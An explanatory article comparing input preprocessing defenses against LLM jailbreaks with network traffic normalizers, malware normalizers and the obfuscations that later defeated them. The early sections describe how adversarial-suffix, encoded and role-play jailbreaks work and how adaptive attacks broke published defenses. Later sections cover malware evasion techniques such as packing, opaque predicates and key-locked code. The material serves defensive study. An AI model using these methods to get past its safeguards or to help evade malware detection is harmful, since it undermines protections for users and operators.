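# Input preprocessing defenses against jailbreaks, compared with malware normalization and image-transformation defenses

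## What preprocessing does to an input, and how to tell whether it works

An input preprocessing defense filters, rewrites or decodes an input before a protected system acts on it. The protected system can be a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, or a separate detector used only to identify dangerous inputs. Antivirus researchers worked on the idea in the early 2000s, and image classifier researchers took it up in the following decade. Since 2023 it has also been used against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked.

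### How a jailbreak differs from a harmful request

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. One of these requests typed unaltered is an ordinary harmful request, and a well-trained model declines it. A jailbreak alters the request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call the forbidden prompt P and the altered version P′, and they count the attack as a success only if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. If a model answers a garbled request about bombs by explaining how to make a bath bomb, the attack has failed even though the model didn't refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the attacker in a jailbreak as the system's own user. In prompt injection, by contrast, a bad actor tries to steer the system away from what its user wants, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

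A publisher's chatbot might have a single rule, never to name the murderer in a new detective novel. In an adversarial suffix attack, the attacker asks "Who did it?" and adds a string of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a human reader, but that an automated search has found makes a refusal less likely. The search is slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a suffix of only 20 tokens, the units of text, often pieces of words, that a language model reads.

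An encoded jailbreak is a request the chatbot would normally refuse, written in Morse code or lookalike letters. Wei and colleagues attribute the weakness to mismatched generalization. A model learns many encodings in its general training, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs, so it can follow an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

A semantic jailbreak might ask for a letter in which a retired detective tells an old friend how a case ended. Every sentence in the prompt is fluent, and preprocessing has no adversarial string to remove and no encoding to decode. Wei and colleagues attribute such jailbreaks to competing objectives, meaning that developers have trained the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and the prompt puts these two goals in conflict.

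Real attacks often combine these. For this reason, *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 papers that has since been updated to May 2026, gives a single attack several labels. A defense that removes the encoding may still leave role-play in the prompt.

### Rejecting, rewriting and normalizing

The simplest operation is rejection, in which the defense either blocks the input or passes it on unchanged. A perplexity filter, for example, blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. A rewriting defense passes on a different text with roughly the same meaning, such as a paraphrase by a second model, which is meant to remove whatever carried the attack. Normalization maps many equivalent inputs to one standard version, the canonical form. It aims to make disguised versions of the same request come out alike, which rewriting does not guarantee.

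Computers already do this routinely to text. The letter Ç can be stored as one character or as a C followed by a separate cedilla, and the two look the same on screen. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) specifies a procedure that makes equivalent strings bit-for-bit identical, so a program can compare them directly. The malware normalizers of the 2000s tried to do the same for disguised programs.

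The meaning of "preprocessing" varies between papers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, call perplexity filtering "detection" and use "preprocessing" only for paraphrasing and for retokenization, which splits the same text into different tokens. Hong and colleagues make a similar distinction. A wider sense that covers all three suits a comparison with antivirus software better, because a malware normalizer is meant to prepare programs for a detector.

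Many implementations make the mistake of checking an input before canonicalizing it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this error with a program that accepts only file paths starting with the name of a safe folder. A path can start with that name and then step back up out of the folder, so it passes the check, and the program works out where the path really leads only afterwards. The remedy is to decode and canonicalize first, check second, and never decode the same input again. This rule fits language models badly, because a model that can read Morse code can decode the input itself after all the checks placed in front of it have run.

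### Inspecting a copy or replacing the input

A defender can use a normalized version of an input in two ways. If the defender inspects a copy, the detector examines the normalized version while the target still receives the original. If the defender replaces the input, the target receives the normalized version as well.

Inspecting a copy leaves ordinary requests intact, apart from those the detector wrongly blocks. The risk is that the detector and the target interpret the same input differently. MITRE calls this an interpretation conflict and notes in *CWE-436* that it usually occurs in firewalls, antivirus software and other intermediaries that rely on predictions of how the endpoint will behave. In one of the entry's examples, an antivirus product missed attachments whose mail headers mixed capital and small letters in an unusual way, though some mail programs could open them. Another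 example is a 1998 paper by Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham, which found that operating systems handled odd network packets so differently that intrusion detectors could not reliably predict how the receiving machine would interpret them. Wei and colleagues make a similar argument about language models when they call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard. For example, a small filter that cannot decode a cipher cannot protect a large model that can.

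Replacing the input removes much of that gap, because the target acts on what the detector examined, but it can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues tested back-translation, which swaps the user's prompt for one reconstructed from the model's own response. Across six commercial models, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 26.5% to 4.6%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to 10.7%. Other implementations may reduce accuracy less, but a loss this large makes the drop in attack success nearly irrelevant.

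### The condition a normalizer has to meet

Write x ~ x′ when two inputs are equivalent to the target. For programs that means the same behavior when they run, and for prompts the same request. The ideal normalizer N satisfies

if x ~ x′, then N(x) = N(x′),

and the detector must recognize the common form. These are separate requirements. A normalizer can merge every disguise perfectly and still hand the result to a detector that sees nothing wrong with it.

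Suppose a filter has to catch the word "café".

| Spelling received | After basic Unicode normalization | After the stronger Unicode form, plus lowercasing |
|---|---|---|
| café, with é stored as one character | café | café |
| café, with e and its accent stored separately | café | café |
| ｃａｆé, in full-width letters | ｃａｆé | café |
| CAFÉ | CAFÉ | café |
| c-a-f-é | c-a-f-é | c-a-f-é |

The basic form meets the condition for the top two rows, and the stronger treatment meets it for four. Neither handles the hyphenated spelling, although any reader understands it. Deleting hyphens would catch it, but would also turn "re-sign" (to sign again) into "resign" (to quit). The Unicode Consortium similarly warns programmers not to apply its own stronger forms blindly to arbitrary text, because they turn exponents into ordinary digits, so 2⁵ becomes 25.

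Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) worked out the condition formally in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*. They wanted to identify who wrote a piece of source code even when an attacker may restyle it without changing what the program does, for example by swapping one kind of loop for another. They treat every possible input as a point in a graph and every permitted change as an edge. Points connected by a chain of edges, ignoring direction, form a component. A classifier withstands all such attacks on a component exactly when it gives every member the same label. A normalizer guarantees this if it maps every member to one fixed member of the component.

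A normalizer that maps everything to the same output passes this test too, and is useless. So the guarantee has a price, which Wang and colleagues also calculate. The best accuracy available under the guarantee is

Acc* = Σ_C max_l Σ_{x∈C} μ(x) · Pr(l | x),

where C runs over the components, μ(x) is how often input x occurs and Pr(l | x) is the chance that its true label is l. In words, each component gets its most common label, and every member with a different true label becomes an error. Permitting one more kind of change can fuse two components. That never raises the best accuracy, and it lowers it whenever the two had different common labels. The method can also overpay. If an attacker can turn x into z₁ or z₂ but cannot go back, the graph ties all three together, even where z₁ and z₂ deserve different verdicts.

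There are two ways to ensure that the detector has been trained on the canonical form. Wang and colleagues retrain the classifier on normalized examples. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Threat Detection and Protection* (2022) instead describes a malware normalizer that reverts each disguised program to the base variant on which the existing detector was trained, so the detector doesn't need retraining.

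For jailbreaks that use encodings, the equivalence is clear enough. NIST discusses an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and calls the semantic distance between the two prompts "precisely zero", so a model should have treated them alike. A suffix is harder, since the normalizer has to know which part of the text to drop. The condition barely applies to the retired detective's letter. A normalizer would have to reduce that letter to "who did it?" while leaving unchanged a novelist's request for help with a letter in her own book, and there is no list of permitted edits from which to draw the graph.

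### What the test results mean

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. Over a set S of harmful requests it is (1/|S|) Σ Y(s), where Y(s) is 1 if a judge, usually another model, finds the answer to s harmful, and 0 otherwise. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of their requests with no attack, and to 24.8% on average under 16 attacks. The model often could not parse the disguised requests, so the lower rate does not mean the attacks had made it safer. A decoder that gave such a model the plain text might well raise the rate of harmful answers. The measured rate also depends on how researchers describe the requested behavior to the judge. On one set of saved outputs, a single judge marked 83–94% as harmful when the researchers described the behavior with the attacker's rewritten prompt, and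 3–18% when they used the original request.

The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that a defense wrongly flags or blocks. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most blocked prompts are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a filter that catches 95 of them with a false positive rate of 1% also blocks 999 harmless prompts, more than ten for each attack it stops. The rate also doesn't measure damage to the answers a model still gives. On Hong and colleagues' open-ended tasks, back-translation raised refusals by only 2.6 points but made the answers much worse.

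Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access lies between the two, but its definition varies. Hong and colleagues use the term when the attacker sees a little extra output, such as token probabilities, which Nasr and colleagues still count as black-box access. Jain and colleagues use it when key parts of the defense stay secret. A gray-box result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker lacked.

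Whether the attacker has responded to the defense is a separate question from how much access the attacker has. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made without the defense in mind. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the specific defense being tested. NIST's definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive ones, but a black-box attacker can also adapt by trying a prompt, reading the reply and trying another. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses adaptively and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original evaluations of most of them had found attack success rates near zero. Two of the 12, which try to keep a model's attention on its user's task, let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. A low attack success rate on a static test is therefore weak evidence for any defense, including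 preprocessing.

### Closed, costlier or displaced

A defense that works at all can have one of three effects on a class of attack. It closes the class if every attack of that kind fails without the defense disrupting ordinary users more than is tolerable. No static test can establish this. It is decent evidence if adaptive attacks within the class keep failing, but only a proof covers attacks nobody has tried.

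Preprocessing may instead make a class of attacks harder, so that the same success takes more queries, computing time or skill. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Jain and colleagues point out that suffix searches already take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and argue that a defense which multiplies that computation is valuable. Nasr and colleagues answer, in effect, that a defense which a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographic sense. The value of such a defense depends largely on whether attackers can share what they find. NIST notes that some optimized strings work for any request and transfer to other models. One attacker can then do the work of finding such a string for everyone who uses it.

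The remaining possibility is displacement, where attackers abandon the class for another that still works. Attack success within the class then falls, but the overall danger stays the same. Hong and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, show how this can happen. Across 16 attacks the average success rate was 4.7%, and most of the fixed disguises scored close to zero. One automated method, which repeatedly generates and refines prompts in response to the model's replies, reached 41.8%. A perfect decoder in front of that model would have blocked attacks that rarely worked anyway, and probably would not have lowered the 41.8%.

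## Undoing obfuscation before the virus scan, 2001 to 2007

An intrusion detector usually reads a copy of the traffic entering a network. Ptacek and Newsham showed that it may interpret that copy differently from the receiving computer. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed changing the traffic itself before either machine reads it. Antivirus researchers soon tried the same approach with program files.

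### Removing ambiguity from network traffic

A detector that can't reassemble messages sent in pieces misses any attack sent that way, but its developers can fix this gap. Even a complete detector can misread traffic, because operating systems resolve irregular traffic in different ways. Some packets also expire between the detector and the receiver, so the detector may read data that never arrives.

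In one of Handley and colleagues' examples, a sender transmits data for the same positions in a stream more than once, with different letters each time. The receiver may end up with "root", "nice", "rice" or several other strings, depending on which packets reach it and which version it keeps. A detector could track every possible reading, but each further ambiguous packet can multiply the readings, and the detector soon runs out of memory.

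Handley and colleagues put a traffic normalizer in the network path. In the example, it keeps the first version of each letter, so the detector and the receiver get the same meaningless string, "noct". Replacing the input works here because the receiver has no other version to act on.

To find ambiguities, the researchers went through the packet headers field by field and asked how an attacker could exploit each possible value. They listed 73 normalizations, and their program, norm, performed 54 of them. The list included some for which they knew of no attack, because these might limit an attacker's options later. On a PC costing under $1,000, norm processed about 101,000 packets a second from a recording of real traffic, not counting the time to move packets in and out of the machine. It made more than 112,000 changes to the 100,000 packets in that recording, nearly all of them trivial.

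Some of the changes affect legitimate users. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it may pass through. Raising the counter ensures that the packet arrives, but it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on low counts. Another normalization removes an option that fast long-distance connections need to perform well. Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site. An attacker can also target the normalizer itself by trying to exhaust the memory it uses to track open connections. The normalizer can respond by blocking traffic, which a passive detector cannot do, but this may let the attacker cut off legitimate connections.

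Normalizers at this level cannot remove some ambiguities. A sender can mark one letter of "robot" as urgent, and the receiving application will then read either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. Both readings are valid. Paxson thought this case unimportant in practice, but concluded that normalizers are "not an all-encompassing solution".

Detectors that inspect a copy still have the original problem. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used detectors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, on every way two pieces of a message can overlap. All three reassembled some overlaps differently from the computers they were meant to protect. Snort and Suricata let an administrator specify how each protected computer resolves overlaps, but their built-in options are based on studies from 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed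 some of their behavior.

### A known program in disguise

Antivirus scanners of the period relied mainly on signatures, which are sequences of bytes typical of one virus and unlikely to occur in harmless programs. These signatures rarely cause false alarms, but a small change to the virus can defeat them. In *Malware normalization*, Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues (2005) described their malware normalizer as the single-computer counterpart of a network traffic normalizer.

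In their threat model, an attacker disguises a malicious program M, which scanners already detect, as M′, which does the same harm. The normalizer tries to turn M′ back into M and passes the result to an ordinary scanner. The model does not cover new malware. Keeping the scanner unchanged was a large part of the appeal, since rival methods that analyzed a program's behavior would have required companies to replace widely used products.

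Unlike norm, the malware normalizer inspects a copy. The files it unpacks generally don't run, because it doesn't rebuild the table listing the system libraries a program needs. The scanners in the tests didn't need that table.

Christodorescu and colleagues handled three kinds of disguise:

- Code reordering shuffles the instructions in the file and adds jumps, so that they still run in the original order.
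- Junk insertion adds semantic nops, stretches of code that change nothing.
- Packing stores the program compressed or encrypted, with a routine that restores it at run time.

They left out two others that they named themselves, swapping the processor registers a program uses and replacing instructions with equivalent ones.

Their running example is a fragment of the Netsky virus that looks up the Windows directory and prepares to copy the virus there. The researchers packed the fragment, inserted junk code into the unpacking routine and then shuffled the routine's code. A scanner found only unreadable data and a scrambled routine for restoring it, so a signature based on the directory lookup no longer matched. The normalizer removed the three layers in reverse order.

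### Putting the code back in order

The first step uses a control-flow graph, in which each instruction is a node and an edge leads to every instruction that may run next. Where execution simply continues to the next instruction without jumping, the edge is called a fall-through edge. The normalizer enforces one rule:

*If an unconditional jump leads to an instruction, exactly one fall-through edge must also lead to it.*

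If an instruction can be reached only by jumps, the programmer could have put it in place of one of those jumps and left out that jump. The normalizer looks for such instructions, deletes one unconditional jump leading to each, and moves the target code into the gap. It repeats this until no such instructions remain.

In the Netsky example, the first four instructions to do any work were on lines 14, 8, 4 and 20 of the listing. The normalizer deleted eleven jumps, leaving the unpacking routine in execution order. It kept the final jump, which leads into the unpacked code.

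### Proving that code does nothing

A list of known junk instructions would not be enough for the next step, because instructions that each change something can cancel out when run together. In the example, one piece of junk saves a value, adds one to the saved copy, restores that copy and subtracts one.

The normalizer therefore divides each function into hammocks, pieces of code with a single entry and a single exit, which it can remove without breaking the surrounding control flow. For each hammock, it uses a decision procedure, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether every register and memory location always holds the same value after the hammock runs as before. If so, it deletes the hammock. In the example, this removed the four instructions and left a short loop.

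### Stopping at the first unpacked instruction

For packed code, the normalizer runs the program in an emulator (a simulated computer) with Windows 2000 installed. It records the latest value the program writes to each memory address. Before each instruction, it checks whether the program has already written to that instruction's address. If so, the program is about to run code it has just produced, so the emulator stops.

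The normalizer then copies the recorded values into a new version of the file and sets the starting point to the address where execution stopped. If the program has several layers of packing, the normalizer repeats the process on the result. In the Netsky example, the loop rewrote the data block one byte at a time, and the final jump led into that block. The emulator stopped there, and the code it recovered matched the original fragment except for label names.

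Antivirus products already used emulators, but to save time they often stopped after a preset limit, so malware could escape detection by stalling. Christodorescu and colleagues' emulator instead stops when a particular event occurs. A program that isn't packed may never produce that event, in which case the emulator runs until the program ends. The prototype had no automatic way to tell packed programs from others.

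The method also assumes that generated code never overwrites existing code, and that the unpacking routine produces the same code whatever the program's input or environment. Later obfuscators broke both assumptions. Christodorescu and colleagues defended the second by arguing that the attacker isn't present when the victim runs the program, so the file has to contain everything needed to unpack it. They admitted that some programs violated the first, but considered them rare in the toolkits of the time.

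### What four scanners detected

The researchers tested four commercial scanners. For reordering and junk insertion, they made many variants of one virus, Beagle.Y, including 1,000 for each level of reordering. For packing, they ran seven common packing tools on several versions of Netsky and Beagle, which gave 90 variants. The table shows the share of variants each scanner detected.

| Disguise | Norton | McAfee | Sophos | ClamAV |
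|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of code reordered | 100% | 36.8% | 33% | 100% |
| 50% of code reordered | 100% | 50.8% | 5% | 100% |
| 90% of code reordered | 100% | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Junk inserted, 10% level | 100% | 65.5% | 35% | 100% |
| Junk inserted, 50% level | 100% | 44% | 27% | 100% |
| Junk inserted, 90% level | 100% | 17.1% | 4.4% | 100% |
| Packed | 60% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 28.9% |
| Packed, then normalized | 75.6% | 94.4% | 83.3% | 82.2% |

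After normalization, all four scanners detected every variant with reordered code or inserted junk. Norton and ClamAV had detected these variants without normalization because their signatures for Beagle.Y matched the virus's data, and reordering and junk insertion change only code. Packing hides the data too, so they did not have this advantage with packed variants.

Detection of the packed files stayed below 100% for two reasons. First, some signatures depend on the address at which a program starts, and certain packers add repair code that runs before the original program, so the normalizer recorded the wrong starting address. When the researchers corrected the address by hand, the scanners identified those viruses reliably. Second, ClamAV had signatures for only the packed form of some viruses, so unpacking them did not help.

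These tests were static, with no attacker adapting to the normalizer. The researchers wrote the tools for reordering and junk insertion themselves, modeling them on malware toolkits, and the normalizer's rules undo exactly what those tools do. The perfect scores show that the rules work on these disguises, but are little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who knows them. The tests also contained only viruses, so they give no false positive rate. A normalizer that preserves what a program does shouldn't often make a harmless program match a specific signature, but the researchers didn't check this.

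Speed was a more immediate obstacle. Reordering and unpacking took 10 to 15 seconds per program, and the search for junk took about three minutes because the normalizer had to run the decision procedures on every hammock. Reassembling the rewritten program still required manual work because the disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions, sometimes made mistakes.

Christodorescu and colleagues also named ways to defeat the normalizer. An attacker can add code that never runs but appears to lead into the next instruction, so that the rule about jumps does not detect a problem. The reordering then stays in place if the normalizer fails to detect that the added code never runs. This can happen, for instance, when the code sits behind an opaque predicate, a condition that always has the same outcome but is hard to analyze. The approach also depends on successful disassembly,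 which other researchers had already shown an attacker could make difficult.

### Signatures taken from the normalized program

*Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, the 2007 journal version by Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues, no longer assumed that a normalizer can always recover the original program. For example, an instruction that adds 1 to a number might be disguised as steps that add 1, subtract 1, add 2 and subtract 1. Removing the first two steps leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while removing the last three leaves "add 1". Both results are correct, and nothing in the disguised code shows which one the virus's author wrote.

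The 2007 system handles such cases with fixed preferences, such as removing the largest piece of junk first. Antivirus companies would then have to run each new sample through the same system and take the signature from the result. This changes their procedure only slightly, but the normalizer no longer works with every existing signature.

Christodorescu and colleagues also separated their algorithms from the program analysis they depend on, which they described as three ideal "oracles". These report where each instruction can lead, whether a piece of code is junk, and what a packed program looks like once unpacked. No program can answer these questions correctly in every case, so real systems have to approximate the oracles. To identify junk, the 2007 system starts with faster methods. It looks for known patterns, then runs the code once on random values, which can prove that a piece is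 not junk. It uses a theorem prover and a model checker, a tool that explores a program's possible states up to a set depth, only after these steps. If the system can't establish that code is junk, it keeps the code, so complicated junk with loops can remain.

The new tests used ten viruses instead of one, with 712 reordered variants and 570 containing junk code. Without normalization, Norton and ClamAV no longer scored 100%. When 90% of the code was reordered, Norton detected 67% of the variants and ClamAV 75.5%, because their signatures matched data in only some of the viruses. Their earlier perfect scores had depended on the chance choice of Beagle.Y as the test virus. After normalization, all four scanners again reached 100%. Opaque predicates remained an unsolved problem, though the researchers noted that real obfuscation tools did not yet use them.

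### Termination and confluence

Fixed preferences don't by themselves guarantee that all variants of a virus end up in the same form. *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting* (Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues, 2006) had already made this objection to the 2005 normalizer, and it showed how to get a guarantee in some cases. The paper dealt with metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their own code as they spread. Each contains an engine that is in effect a list of instruction sequences and their replacements.

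It might seem enough to extract the list and apply it backwards. A toy virus written in letters shows why it isn't. Suppose its engine can replace C with AB, and E with BD. Backwards, that gives two rules:

1. AB → C
2. BD → E

Now take a copy that contains ABD. Rule 1 turns it into CD, and rule 2 turns it into AE. Neither rule can change either result any further. Yet CD and AE are the same virus, since the engine can expand both into ABD, and a signature for one misses the other. A third rule repairs this:

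3. CD → AE

ABD now becomes AE whichever rule comes first, and so does a copy that starts out as CD.

A set of rules is terminating if no sequence of steps can go on forever. The toy rules are terminating because the first two shorten the string, while the third keeps its length but removes a D, which no rule puts back. Adding AE → CD as a fourth rule would make the set non-terminating, because a normalizer could then switch between AE and CD endlessly.

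A set of rules is confluent if, whenever a string can be rewritten into two different strings, further steps can turn both into the same string. Rules 1 and 2 alone are not confluent, as ABD shows. Adding rule 3 makes the set confluent, because ABD is the only pattern in which two rules apply to the same letter.

A unique canonical form requires termination, which ensures that every string reaches a final form, and confluence, which ensures that no string reaches more than one. When both hold, two strings are variants of each other if and only if their final forms are identical. In the graph of permitted changes that Wang and colleagues later used for source code, each component then has one fixed representative.

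Walenstein and colleagues proposed a general method in which an analyst writes the engine's replacements as rules. Each rule replaces a sequence with a shorter one or, if the lengths are equal, with the one that comes first in a fixed alphabetical order. Applying the rules therefore always terminates. The Knuth-Bendix completion procedure, a standard method from mathematical logic, then searches for overlaps like ABD and adds a rule for each. New rules can create new overlaps, so the procedure may never finish. If it finishes, all variants of a program, and no other programs, reduce to the same form.

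In real engines, unlike the toy one, some replacements are harmless only if the program no longer needs the value in a certain register, and checking this can take a lot of computation or be impossible. To reduce the computation, the researchers ignored these conditions but applied the unconditional rules first.

They tried this on a virus called W32.Evol, which they estimated could produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ different copies in its second generation. They derived 55 rules from its engine, and 50 of these overlapped with others. The test set had 26 variants from six generations, and by the sixth the average program had grown from 2,182 lines to 8,455. Without any added rules, the normalizer reduced those sixth-generation programs to about 2,204 lines, over 98% of them shared with the normalized original. After the researchers added rules by hand to complete the set, all 26 variants were reduced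 to the same 2,166 lines. Normalizing a program took between 2.5 and 11.2 seconds of processor time on average, depending on the generation.

Because the prototypes ignored the conditions, they applied some rules wrongly, at three places with the added rules and at two without them. The common form was therefore not quite a faithful version of the virus. Walenstein and colleagues thought a harmless program was very unlikely to differ from W32.Evol on only a few lines. This is plausible, but they didn't test any harmless programs.

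The guarantee covers only one engine, which an analyst must first reverse-engineer. Walenstein and colleagues considered this tolerable because signatures can't detect unknown malware either, and virus writers mostly reused existing engines. The team also recognized that a virus writer might deliberately choose replacements for which completion never finishes.

### Compiler optimization and near matches

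*Using Code Normalization for Fighting Self-Mutating Malware* (Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga, 2006) describes a way to normalize a self-mutating virus without knowing the engine that mutates it. The method is based on the observation that such a virus has to analyze its own code to change it again, so its changes must be fairly easy to compute and should be possible to reverse. The changes also leave the code full of useless steps, and compilers, which translate source code into machine code, already have methods for removing those.

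The normalizer first writes out every effect of each instruction. Subtracting one from a register, for example, also updates six status flags. The normalizer then carries known values forward into later calculations, deletes results that the program never uses, simplifies the arithmetic and removes branches that can never run. Each step can expose more code for the others to simplify, so the normalizer repeats them until nothing improves.

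Bruschi and colleagues didn't expect all variants to become identical. They compared programs by a fingerprint of seven counts: the nodes and edges in the control-flow graph, direct and indirect calls, direct and indirect jumps, and conditional jumps. The distance between two pieces of code a and b is

d(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (mᵢ,ₐ − mᵢ,ᵦ)² ),

where mᵢ,ₐ is the i-th count for a, mᵢ,ᵦ is the same count for b, and i runs from 1 to 7. The counts are whole numbers, so any distance below 1 means that the fingerprints are identical.

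The test used 114 samples of a virus called MetaPHOR, produced by letting it infect one dummy program after another. The virus encrypts its main body, so the test covered only the decryption routine, which also mutates. Before normalization, 29 of the 114 routines had the same fingerprint as the original. Afterwards 85 did, and the routines had about 57% fewer instructions. Most of the remaining differences came from stray bytes after the end of a routine, which the disassembler had mistaken for instructions.

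Bruschi and colleagues also measured harmless functions from ordinary system programs. Their text gives 1,000 functions, but the counts in their table add up to 949. None had the virus's fingerprint, and four were at a distance between 1 and 2 from it. A scanner that required identical fingerprints would have caught 75% of the samples with no false alarms. Accepting distances below 2 would have caught 91%, with a false match on about one harmless function in 240. At that rate, a scanner that checked every function would raise a false alarm on most large programs, which can contain thousands of functions.

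Such a scanner would have been too slow anyway. The short decryption routines took less than a second each, but functions in general took between 0.2 and 8 seconds, and whole programs took what the researchers called an enormous amount of time. They also predicted viruses with branches that depend on a function too complex to evaluate without running it. They found no such branches in MetaPHOR and expected the danger to stay limited, because a virus has to generate these functions automatically every time it mutates.

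## How malware authors answered normalization, from 2007

The first malware normalizers relied on several assumptions about disguised programs, and most of these failed within a few years. Academic researchers broke some of these assumptions before criminals did and published the new obfuscations as warnings, so the publication of a technique doesn't show that real malware used it.

### Jump targets that static analysis cannot read

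Christodorescu and colleagues' normalizer put shuffled code back in order by working out where each jump leads. This is normally easy because the jump instruction contains the address as a constant. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) replaced such addresses with opaque constants, which are calculations that always produce the same number. It is hard to establish this by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The same replacement can hide where a program keeps its data and which system functions it calls.

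A simple opaque constant works by creating more intermediate possibilities than an analyzer can track, but a defender who knows the scheme could adapt to it. Moser and colleagues therefore based a stronger version on 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The calculation gives a constant result only because no choice of values satisfies its formula. To prove that the result is constant, an analyzer has to show that the formula can't be satisfied, and no known method does this quickly for every formula.

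The researchers rewrote three worms, variants of Klez and MyDoom, and ran four commercial scanners on them. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three. McAfee and AntiVir each still detected two because their signatures also matched bytes in the worms' data, as Norton's and ClamAV's had for Beagle.Y. A research detector that looked for programs copying their own files, regardless of the exact instructions they used, recognized all three original worms but none of the rewritten versions.

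Rewriting more than tripled the average size of a program, and large 3SAT formulas sometimes made the code 30 times bigger. Moser and colleagues doubted that the added size would deter a malware author, although they hadn't yet seen such techniques in real malware. A more serious weakness is that a running program has to calculate its own constants, so an emulator can read the results.

### Code locked with a key that the file does not contain

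Running the program helps only if it does something revealing. Christodorescu and colleagues had assumed that a packed file contains everything needed to unpack it, but an attacker can supply part of it later. A bot (an infected computer), for instance, waits for commands over the internet.

An ordinary bot program includes a list of the commands it accepts, which an analyst can read. In *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation*, Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) built a tool that replaces each command with a cryptographic hash, which is easy to check a command against but infeasible to reverse. The tool then encrypts the code that carries out the command, using the command itself as the key. The program can decrypt the code when the right command arrives. Until then, neither static analysis nor an emulator can recover it from the file without guessing the command.

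The researchers applied the tool to seven real malware programs with 92 triggers in total, and it concealed all the code behind 87 of them. The tool works only when a single exact value sets off the behavior. A program that attacks between the 11th and the 19th of the month has no unique key, so its code stays readable. Short or predictable keys are also weak. If the trigger is one day of the month, an analyst needs at most 31 guesses. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that the hashing and decryption routines may make a program easier to detect unless the attacker disguises them too.

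### Programs that never unpack completely

The 2005 normalizer assumed that a packed program is fully in memory when its unpacked code starts to run. Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues (2015), in *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection*, checked how often this and similar assumptions hold. They traced each program in an emulator and recorded which instructions wrote which others. They define a layer as code that an earlier layer wrote and the program then ran.

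Researchers sorted packers into six types by how hard it is to retrieve the original program. They used two sets of samples, the first containing 685 samples from 389 publicly available packers. The second contained malware submitted to a public analysis service between 2007 and 2014 that appeared to be packed with its authors' own routines.

| Type | How the program unpacks | Off-the-shelf packers | Custom-packed malware |
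|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores everything, then starts the program | 173 (25.3%) | 443 (7.3%) |
| II | Several routines run in sequence, each restoring the next | 56 (8.2%) | 752 (12.4%) |
| III | Control moves back and forth between layers before the program starts | 352 (51.4%) | 3,993 (65.6%) |
| IV | Parts of the packer keep running alongside the fully restored program | 86 (12.6%) | 843 (13.8%) |
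| V | The packer restores pieces of the program only when needed | 6 (0.9%) | 46 (0.8%) |
| VI | The packer also hides each piece again after use | 12 (1.8%) | 11 (0.2%) |

Even Type III can make a simple unpacker fail. In 14% of the custom-packed samples, the last layer did not contain the original code, so an unpacker that assumes it does may give the scanner part of the packer instead. One sample packed with ACProtect, a commercial protector, had 216 layers, with the original program in the second.

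With Type V, a copy of memory taken at the end contains every piece that ran, but pieces that never ran stay hidden. With Type VI, no single copy is enough, so an analyst has to take many and join them. Armadillo, another commercial protector, can split the work between two processes, one of which supplies the other with a page of code at a time. No general-purpose unpacker published by then could handle Types V and VI.

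Yet only 57 of the 6,088 custom-packed samples used either type, and Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found no trend toward greater complexity over the seven years. Complex packers take more work to write and slow the program down. The researchers also suggested that an average Type III packer was already enough to get past automated scanners, in which case malware authors would have had no reason to write more complex ones.

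The sample may understate the variety of packing. The researchers selected files with a highly random-looking section, which is typical of compressed or encrypted data, but some malware deliberately avoids looking random. The six types also leave out virtualization-based protectors. These translate a program into the instructions of an invented processor and include an interpreter for them, so the original machine code may never reappear in memory.

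### What a perfect normalizer would have to decide

Some of these failures come from the limits of particular tools, but a perfect normalizer is also impossible in theory. It would give two programs the same output exactly when they behave alike, so comparing the outputs would show whether any two programs were equivalent. Such a test could also determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

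Even recognizing that a program unpacks itself is undecidable in general. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof. For any program P, one can build a second program that imitates P step by step and, if P stops, runs its own data as code, which counts as unpacking. A detector that always recognized unpacking could therefore be used to determine whether P stops.

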